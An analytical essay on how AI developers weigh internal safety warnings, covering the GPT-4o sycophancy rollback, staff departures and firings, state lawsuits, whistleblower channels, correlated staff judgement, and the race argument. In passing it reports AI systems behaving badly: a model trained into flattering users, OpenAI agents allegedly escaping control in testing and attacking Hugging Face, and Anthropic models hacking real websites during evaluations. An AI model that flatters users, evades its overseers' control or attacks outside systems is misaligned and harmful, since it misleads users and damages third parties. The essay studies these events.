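The evidence against the testers' warnings was weaker than it looked. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, so a flattering model could score as well as any other. The user trial measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers, how much people used the model, and similar signals. People often enjoy flattery, so they might rate a flattering model highly.

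The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Training therefore pushed the model toward winning users' approval, which the trial then measured. Suppose, for illustration, that users like 80% of sound updates and 90% of flattering ones. A successful trial should then slightly raise the company's estimate of the odds that the update is flattering, multiplying them by 1.125.

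### Self-deception or a reasonable mistake?

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Under that framing, the testers had to justify a delay, but the good results needed no further checking. Probably none of the tests would have caught what the testers were sensing. OpenAI also had an obvious motive to release an update that users seemed to like. Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trials outweigh the testers' concerns.

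But the decision may have looked reasonable at the time. The AI newsletter Interconnects estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release, and points out that odd models are common during development and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year. If testers had felt that most of those were slightly off, the company would have learned little from the same remark about this one.

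OpenAI's process also gave this kind of warning little power to block a launch. Tests for dangerous misuse could do so, but the company used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says there are signs that OpenAI released the update prematurely. It quotes Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, who said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. This evidence could reflect haste and carelessness rather than a bias toward the conclusion OpenAI wanted.

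OpenAI seems more likely to have made a reasonable decision that went wrong than to have deceived itself. It reversed course within days, called the launch "the wrong call" and said its testers had noticed something its measurements missed. These admissions are weaker evidence than they would have been before the release, because users could already see the problem when OpenAI made them.

OpenAI's records of earlier launches could change this verdict. If they show that the company had released a model with poor measurements because testers liked it, but had never held back one with good measurements because testers were uneasy, then it was holding bad news to a stricter standard. A pre-launch message warning that user trials reward flattery could also change the verdict, especially if the person who made the decision had read it.

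OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behavior problems based on qualitative signals, even when user trials look good. It could publish how many launches its testers have delayed. If they have delayed none after dozens of updates, the testers' written comments would show whether they had found nothing serious or the promise had changed little.

### Warnings that became public

A year earlier, OpenAI had faced complaints about its handling of safety. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who co-led its research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed safety testing of the original GPT-4o into one week before its May launch. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete the tests but wasn't the best way to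 do them. OpenAI said it had not cut corners.

On June 4, 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies had important private information about risks and only weak obligations to share it. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism, to set up anonymous channels to boards, regulators and outside experts, and not to punish people who go public after other channels fail. *Time* covered the letter under a stronger headline, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024). Having private information about a danger is different from hiding it, so an investigator should read the letter itself.

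People have continued to leave with public warnings, but these are not always about how their employer handled a concern.

| Date | Who left | Public warning | What it reveals about the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | Products had taken priority over safety, and his team struggled to get computing power | Computing records could confirm the second claim |
| January 2025 (announced) | Steven Adler, OpenAI | The race toward AGI is a very risky gamble | Little, since it concerns the whole industry |
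| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | People there constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most | Something about the culture, but no particular decision |
| By September 2026 | A researcher at Anthropic | AI is on a dangerous course | Little, since an attack by OpenAI's agents contributed to the resignation |

The last entry comes from NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Counting it as a sign that Anthropic ignores warnings would mean blaming Anthropic partly for an incident at a rival.

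A resignation shows that someone held a view strongly enough to give up a job, although they may also have had other reasons to leave. It doesn't show that the view is right or that managers failed to consider it. The resignation can also change the balance of opinion among those who remain.

An investigator needs to compare clusters of departures with ordinary turnover. In a team of 30 where each person has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, three people will leave on average, but six or more will leave about 7% of the time. Among six such teams at different companies, the chance that at least one loses six or more people in a year is 37%. Reporters will naturally write about that team. An investigator learns more by asking each person who left what they had told their managers, when, and what answer they got.

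### The October 2026 firings

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to NPR, OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, each more than once, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns.

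The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him only verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and didn't say what he had done wrong. Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation while they worked on it. Wang's case instead involved access to an executive's email. She says that she had permission to use the account for recruiting, that the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

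Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the policies in force at the time, the messages in question and any written reasons the company has for the firings. OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason it can't discuss. Even if it was right, the firings could discourage other employees from speaking up. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, and may avoid all of them. Korbak and colleagues say this is already happening, but they are not neutral observers and no longer work there.

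At least before the firings, many employees were willing to disagree in public. In July, 394 people at OpenAI signed a petition calling for the industry to slow development of the most advanced AI.

### What the lawsuits allege

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the Attorney General's Office, makes its allegations "on information and belief", which means the state believes them but may not have direct knowledge of them. No court has yet decided whether they are true.

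The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness, broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also says OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If OpenAI's leaders knew all this while telling people that the tests were secure, they were misleading the public rather than themselves.

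The complaint is less definite about the weeks before the attack, alleging that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Staff could only have ignored signs they had noticed. If they simply missed the signs, there may have been no warning to pass on, and the failure was in monitoring. About a week later, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). That wording left out the possibility that OpenAI had only missed them. Accusations can become stronger as they are relayed to the public, much as warnings tend to soften as they move up a company, so both need checking against the original.

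Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1 over risks to ChatGPT's users. The state's attorney general said the defendants had "ignored internal and external safety warnings" (Fortune, 2026). This is also an allegation. To support it, Florida would need to show who gave the warnings, who received them and what the recipients did next.

If the cases go ahead, the states may obtain internal messages that would settle some of these questions. California says that OpenAI has so far given it mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, which are unlikely to contain warnings from one employee to another. Members of Congress have also asked Anthropic about warnings, after its models hacked real websites during evaluations. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including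 whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident.

### Channels for raising concerns

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, employees who think the company has broken the policy can report it, anonymously if they wish, to their choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who doesn't report to that officer. They can take complaints about the officer to a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports, including unsubstantiated ones. Anthropic also promises to protect people who make reports and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

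This process for reporting violations may not help an employee who thinks a "low" risk should be "medium", but that employee can comment on the draft risk report. The comments go with the report to the executives who approve it, then to the board and the trust, but the policy doesn't require them to be passed on verbatim. If someone summarizes them, directors may never see the sharpest objections.

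Anthropic also relies on the 200 or more employees who see the complete report to object if the public version leaves out too much. A lack of objections would be stronger evidence if someone asked each of them directly. For its pilot sabotage report, Anthropic (2025) did ask an internal stress-testing team and METR whether the redactions were appropriate.

For its August 2026 report, Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything the company knew. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes and opened with a note that having a Claude model assess Anthropic was a conflict of interest. An outside reviewer running a similar search could find informal warnings that never reached the official process, such as a 2025 message mentioning that contractor chats had no filters, but would miss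 concerns that nobody wrote down.

Other companies promise less in their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues checked companies' frameworks for a dedicated executive risk officer, someone staff could take a concern about a launch to. Anthropic scored 75%, three other companies scored 25%, and the median was zero. A company may have such an officer without mentioning the role in its framework, but then employees and outsiders have no public commitment to hold the company to.

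California's SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. Frontier developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors at least quarterly. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

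SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues inside the company. It doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. The law also counts a single incident as a catastrophe only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An expert tester who felt a chatbot was slightly off would therefore have to rely on the company's own process.

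## Estimating how independent staff opinions are

Employees' agreement that a model is safe may be weak evidence even when they all feel free to speak. If twenty people draw the same conclusion from the same flawed test result, an outsider who counts opinions will mistake one error for twenty confirmations. Correlated belief is agreement of this kind, which arises when people were selected in similar ways, rely on the same information or have the same incentives.

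### Why colleagues agree

People mostly apply to companies whose work they already find acceptable, and those who come to doubt it are more likely to leave. Suppose 400 of 1,000 qualified researchers think building frontier AI is acceptable, and 20% of them join a developer, along with 2% of the other 600. The developer then employs 80 people who approve and 12 who don't, so 87% of its staff approve. If 10% of those who approve and 30% of those who don't leave each year, and nobody replaces them, the share who approve rises to 92% after two years without anyone changing their mind.

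Jacob Coxon, who researched how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He said neither company was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Other doubters move to a rival. Jan Leike, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 with a public warning and now works at Anthropic. Such moves can make opinions within each company more alike even if the industry as a whole stays just as divided.

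Developers also attract people who think AI is dangerous, though. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. If worried people kept leaving, we might expect the longest-serving staff to be the least worried, so his remark is some evidence against departures having a strong effect. But it is one person's impression, and the earliest employees may have been unusually worried when they joined.

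Outsiders should therefore ask what the staff agree about. Hiring probably selects for people who think it is acceptable for the company to build powerful AI, and much less for people who think AI is safe. No frontier developer appears to publish how the views of staff who leave compare with those of staff who stay, so outsiders can't measure how strong the selection is.

Colleagues also see the same evidence. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu modeled the correlation between judges using five factors and found that overlap in the information the judges rely on was central. People at an AI company read the same internal documents, discuss them with the same friends and hear the same replies to critics. Most also own shares, which gives them the same financial reason to hope for good news.

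### The effective number of opinions

Averaging many opinions helps because one person's error tends to cancel another's, but errors that people share don't cancel. If n people are about equally accurate, and r is the average correlation between their errors, then

effective number of independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

This follows from the variance of an average. If one person's error has variance v, the average of n independent opinions has an error variance of v ÷ n. If the errors have correlation r, the variance is v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. The effective number is the number of independent people whose average opinion would be equally accurate. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

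The table applies the formula to 16 people, the number Anthropic surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6. The last column gives the approximate likelihood ratio when all 16 answer "safe", assuming that each person is twice as likely to give that answer when the model is safe as when it isn't.

| Correlation (r) | Effective number | Likelihood ratio from 16 matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 65,536 |
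| 0.1 | 6.4 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the evidence. Asking more colleagues doesn't help much, because the effective number of independent opinions can never exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, a survey of 1,000 employees is worth slightly less than two independent opinions.

One outsider whose errors are unrelated to the staff's would raise the total from 1.9 to 2.9. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) examines how much one more expert adds. To get the full benefit, the company would have to give about a third of the weight to her opinion. If it added her as a seventeenth respondent, her answer would barely change the average.

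People don't seem to make this correction naturally. *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors* (Budescu and Yu, 2007) reports three studies in which decision makers combined advice. Their confidence depended partly on how much the advisers agreed, but not on how much the advisers' information overlapped. An executive who receives 16 matching answers will probably be more confident than she should be.

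### Estimating the correlation

A company could estimate r from questions that later have clear answers. Suppose 16 employees each predict 20 test scores before anyone runs the tests. The company squares each person's errors and averages them, then does the same for the errors of the group's average prediction. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the effective number. If the first figure is 100 and the second is 40, the 16 people are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and r is about 0.36.

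*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured something similar for AI models that act as judges. Nine leading models from seven families judged language problems that 100 people had also labeled. The nine were worth only about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.44 in the formula above. Employees may be more or less alike than AI models, but the result shows that a panel that looks varied can have very similar blind spots.

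Few companies would have enough past predictions to measure r precisely. With only ten questions, the estimated correlation between two people could easily be off by 0.3. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* explains that errors in estimating correlations can make a combined forecast worse than a simple average. r can also differ by subject, since staff who make independent errors about coding tests may share a mistaken belief about biology. When there is little data, it is safer to try several values, such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and check whether the conclusion holds for each.

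### What surveys show about developers' staff

No published survey appears to compare a representative sample of frontier developers' staff with academics, forecasters and the public on AI risk or timelines. The closest surveys cover AI researchers or experts in general.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025), began with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public. The 2026 figures in the table come from the panel's eighth survey, reported in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

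| Question | Source | Researchers or experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | O'Donovan and colleagues | 87% | Not asked | 57% (UK, 2023) |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | O'Donovan and colleagues | 9% | Not asked | 28% (UK, 2023) |
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | Forecasting Research Institute | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
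| Median year when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, if they do before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 | 2047 | Not reported |
| Median year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | Forecasting Research Institute | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

Experts are more optimistic than the public, but this is weak evidence about the views of developers' staff. About 77% of the researchers in the 2024 survey worked at universities or research organizations. Those at companies were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks, but this group included researchers at any firm that employs them to work on AI. Only 3% of all respondents named existential risk as the one thing that worried them most. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that this share was about the same in universities and industry.

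Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, policy experts and people in industry. But only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel did not report their answers separately, and a sample of 20 would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Staff at leading labs were also less likely to take part, making up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who responded. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also does not report lab staff separately, instead grouping its 111 experts into safety researchers, academics and industry professionals.

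Staff have also expressed their views outside surveys. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Coxon was one of the Anthropic signatories.

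We can't tell from these numbers what share of each company's staff agreed, because people who disagreed had nothing to sign. The signatures also weren't independent. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its cofounders signed, which may have encouraged their employees to sign or made them feel safe doing so. Still, 267 people signed anonymously.

Qureshi summarizes a podcast about long, off-the-record interviews with researchers at frontier labs. The researchers acknowledged the risks but kept building, and almost none could say what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Speaking off the record may make people franker, but interviews like these can't show how common a view is.

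### The security standard

Staff beliefs about Anthropic's former commitment to protect its models from state-backed hackers may have been correlated. Oliver Habryka says he repeatedly told employees that the commitment was unachievable and that the company would change the standard before it had to meet it. By his account, almost every employee he spoke to dismissed this, and many told him to defer to Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, who they said believed the company was on track. In February 2026, Holden Karnofsky wrote that he saw no plausible path to that level of security in time without a pause or something close to one.

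If Habryka's account is accurate, the employees' agreement was very weak evidence. Suppose 20 people all rely on Clinton's opinion, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Together, their opinions provide about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Employees outside the security team had good reason to defer to an expert. But Habryka, or a new recruit who heard the same answer from 20 people, would have been wrong to treat those answers as 20 separate assessments.

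This account comes only from Habryka, a critic who described the conversations after he seemed to have been proved right. He may remember the dismissals better than the agreement. The employees he met at events weren't a random sample, and his account of Clinton's view is secondhand. He has only an amateur background in computer security and says he is still not very confident about the question.

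Karnofsky was judging only whether Anthropic could meet the standard within about two years, so his statement doesn't fully settle who was right, either. An employee who thought the company wouldn't need it until much later could reasonably have believed there was enough time. In that case, the mistake would have been about the speed of AI progress rather than security.

Private estimates from the time would help explain what happened. If Anthropic's security engineers gave the plan poor odds while everyone else was confident, that confidence had spread without supporting evidence. If the engineers were confident too, the experts had made the mistake themselves. Either way, it was convenient to believe that the standard was achievable, because then Anthropic would probably never have to act on its promise to pause.

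### Critics and reviewers

Critics of AI companies can also agree for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. People who think AI might cause a catastrophe are more likely to work on preventing one, and many of them read the same forums and know each other. When critics accused Anthropic of breaking its promise to pause, Karnofsky noted that the evidence he had seen was mostly one quotation from Hubinger. A dozen people citing the same quotation provide about one piece of evidence. Habryka's memories of his own conversations are a separate piece, even though he belongs to the same community.

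Survey organizers can have shared backgrounds too. AI Impacts runs a series of surveys of AI researchers. In the 2022 survey, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers thought a later survey in the series leaned toward alarm. It also notes that AI Impacts received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder that promotes effective altruism. Open Philanthropy also supported the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, where 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people invited. Murphy and colleagues gave those respondents less weight to correct for this, and the overall results barely changed. That is reassuring, but reweighting can only correct for characteristics that researchers have measured.

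The people who review developers often have close ties to them. Karnofsky, for example, worked with METR before he joined Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the company's board and safety committee in September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In an online discussion of Anthropic's policy, one commenter named 14 METR employees who had long been part of the AI safety community. A METR employee replied that only two or three had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining.

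Suppose a company and its reviewer both rate a risk as low, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Their two opinions are then worth only 1.25 independent ones (2 ÷ 1.6). The correlation may be lower when the reviewer runs its own tests, as METR did for Claude Opus 4.6. Their shared background could also make reviewers lenient toward friends, or lead both sides to overestimate the danger. Disagreement between them can be more informative than agreement, because we would expect people with so much in common to agree.

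### When agreement reflects expertise

Staff may agree simply because they know more. Radiologists who trained together will give the same diagnosis when a bone is clearly broken, and their friendship is no reason to doubt it. The formula allows for this because r measures the correlation between people's errors, not their opinions. If everyone's errors are small, they do little harm even when they are highly correlated.

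There is some evidence that developers' shared beliefs about AI progress reflect expertise. Leaders of frontier labs predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while most of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected slower progress. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. By May 8, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. But expertise about models may not extend to other parts of a company's work, such as keeping out state-backed hackers.

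A developer could test whether its staff agree because of expertise or because of selection or incentives. It would give its private evidence to equally skilled outsiders with no stake in the company, then ask both groups to predict something that will soon have a clear answer. If the agreement comes from expertise, the outsiders should move toward the staff's view after seeing the evidence, and the staff's predictions should be accurate. If it comes from selection or incentives, the outsiders should still disagree, and the staff's errors should mostly favor the company.

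For example, staff and outsiders could each estimate how often hired hackers will manage to steal a dummy copy of a model. Suppose the staff say 10%, the outsiders say 40%, and the hackers then succeed in 8 of 20 independent attempts. If the staff were right, 8 or more successes would occur in only about one in 2,400 such sets of 20 attempts.

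## Testing the argument that someone less careful would build it anyway

People at rival AI developers often share one belief: if their company stopped, someone less careful would build the technology anyway. Anthropic relied on this argument in February 2026 when it dropped its general commitment to pause. The argument may be correct, but it is also convenient, because it compares a company with an imagined replacement instead of with an acceptable level of risk. It needs four premises:

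1. Somebody will build the technology whether or not this company takes part.
2. This company is safer than whoever would replace it.
3. Its taking part doesn't speed up the race much.
4. Leading the race lets it reduce the risk.

### From Google to China

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They launched OpenAI that December. The email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, gave no evidence that Google would be careless.

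Later emails bear on the third premise, because they show that a plan to offer an alternative to Google turned into a contest with it within nine months. In November 2015, OpenAI's cofounder Greg Brockman hoped to enter the field "as a neutral group". On launch day, Altman heard that Google's DeepMind was about to make everyone huge counteroffers, and suggested raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016, Musk wrote that OpenAI had to hire the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind".

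Musk, who now runs xAI, later gave a version of the argument without the second premise. In June 2025, in remarks quoted in If Anyone Builds It, he said he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not". This may explain why abstaining would achieve little, but it is no reason to think that joining would make AI safer.

Anthropic's version has all four premises. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was founded on the theory that its existence could make AI less risky overall. He also says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Downes (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier* an earlier statement by Anthropic that a pause by one company would "change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

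If Anyone Builds It objects that the fear of China came later, and that people gave other reasons when OpenAI began. Altman's 2015 email fits this, since the rival he named was Google. The conclusion has stayed the same while the reason for it changed, but that is a weak marker of self-deception here, because the most worrying rival can really change in eleven years.

### The arithmetic

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if a careful developer leads and 20% if a careless one does. If the careful developer stays out, the careless one leads. If it takes part, it has a 40% chance of leading, but its presence makes everyone hurry, which adds *a* percentage points of risk whoever leads:

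risk if it takes part = 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% + *a* = 16% + *a*

Taking part therefore helps only if *a* is below 4 points. More generally, it helps if

*a* < chance of leading × (risk if the careless developer leads − risk if the careful one leads)

Nobody can measure any of these inputs, so a developer has to estimate them. It also has a reason to prefer some estimates to others. The table compares two invented sets of estimates.

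| Input | Less flattering | More flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if we lead | 12% | 10% |
| Risk if a rival leads | 18% | 20% |
| Our chance of leading | 30% | 40% |
| Risk added by haste | 3 points | 2 points |
| Risk if we stay out | 18% | 20% |
| Risk if we take part | 19.2% | 18% |
| Effect of taking part | 1.2 points worse | 2 points better |

No single change to the less flattering estimates reverses the answer. But of the six possible pairs of changes, five reverse it and the sixth makes taking part exactly neutral. An employee who is slightly too kind to her company on two questions can easily reach the wrong conclusion without making any error large enough for a colleague to notice.

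The calculation also assumes that only a careless developer could take the careful one's place. Suppose there is a 25% chance that an equally careful company would lead if the first company stayed out. The risk without the first company is then 17.5%. If the first company's participation raises the chance of a careful leader to 40%, taking part helps only if *a* is below 1.5 points.

A pessimist about AI may reject the argument without thinking the careful developer is careless. If the risk is 95% when the careful developer leads and 99% when the careless one does, taking part helps only if *a* is below 1.6 points. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much care reduces the risk, which can't be inferred from the overall level of danger.

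### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a mathematical model to show why competition can make every team less careful. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins the race. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

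A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward the rival. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the parameter µ is large, skill matters more to winning than cutting corners does.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e ÷ µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the cost are equal:

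s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. The table applies the model's formulas for three levels of knowledge, with µ = 2 throughout.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
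| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capabilities. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams compete.

Knowledge of other teams' capabilities is dangerous because a team that learns it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more to gain from taking risks. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and one that is ahead by 1 chooses complete safety. This is a problem for outsiders who want developers to publish more about what their models can do, although Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust that an agreement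 would need.

A company that joins the race adds a team, which in the model is a reason to expect *a* to be above zero. The model also casts doubt on the second premise, because all its teams have the same values and become less safe only in response to competition. A developer that feels careful today might behave much like its rivals once they catch up. If its staff come to believe that a rival's success would be terrible, *e* rises and they will accept more risk to prevent that success.

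The model has one race, one winner and no regulator, and it doesn't allow for a team that values safety for its own sake. Real developers release many AI systems and can change course after an accident. So the percentages in the table are not forecasts, but the model shows how a race could lead careful companies to neglect safety.

### Karnofsky's defense

In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, Holden Karnofsky gives the best case for taking part in the AI race. He thinks too many people in AI don't believe in the risks, or don't care about them, and simply want to win. In his view, they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, and would find it easier to hire people who want to be at the frontier. He therefore disagrees with the many people who see AI as a coordination problem, in which every company wants to slow down but races because the others do.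 He accepts that racing would be wrong in that situation, just as littering is wrong even when one person's litter makes little difference.

Karnofsky also imagines everyone who shares his worries staying away from AI companies. He expects that progress would slow a little because fewer talented people would work on it, and that the remaining companies would get the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to develop more slowly, but he thinks staying away would do more harm than good.

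That is because he sees three ways to reduce risk that work much better for a company at the frontier. Such a company can make safeguards cheap enough for its rivals to copy, benefit from a reputation for responsibility and so lead others to compete for one, and tell the world how powerful models behave. He compares the first with campaigns for cage-free eggs, which his former organization, Open Philanthropy, funded. Food companies made pledges quickly because the pledges cost them little, and he estimates that they kept perhaps half or more of them.

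There is some evidence that Anthropic has influenced laws and other companies. Williams and Freund say that the safety frameworks that began with Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Amodei says that when recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, and Mowshowitz (2026) worries in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some candidates may praise a practice just to fit in.

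Evidence for the second premise is thinner. Anthropic's top score from Stelling and colleagues was for its framework, not its conduct. A few years ago, Karnofsky wasn't sure a company could compete at the frontier and still put safety first. He now thinks Anthropic is doing so, but says this may not last and reminds listeners that he isn't neutral.

### The cost of speeding things up

Mowshowitz addresses the third and fourth premises. He argues that Anthropic, by racing to build superintelligence in order to set a good example, leads others to copy both the example and the race. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place.

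Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that setting an example works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote, he says that setting an example still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Anthropic's achievements therefore support the fourth premise's case for leading only if the company wouldn't have made them from slightly further back.

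Amodei's views on timing allow a rough check on *a*. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. Suppose two extra years would halve the 16% risk in the earlier example, a reduction of 4 points a year. If a developer's participation has brought dangerous AI forward by one year, *a* is 4 points, which cancels the benefit of taking part. If it has brought dangerous AI forward by six months, *a* is 2 points and half the benefit remains.

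Karnofsky predicts that an exit would slow AI only slightly, which suggests a small *a*, but testing the argument requires a numerical estimate of the slowdown. A company can't consistently believe that a year's delay would be very valuable and that a year's acceleration hardly matters.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He said that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could cause catastrophic damage, and he worried that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

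His plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The plan doesn't involve halting training.

Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This explanation is consistent with honest learning, since he says what changed and when. The call is also hard to reconcile with a simple denial of danger.

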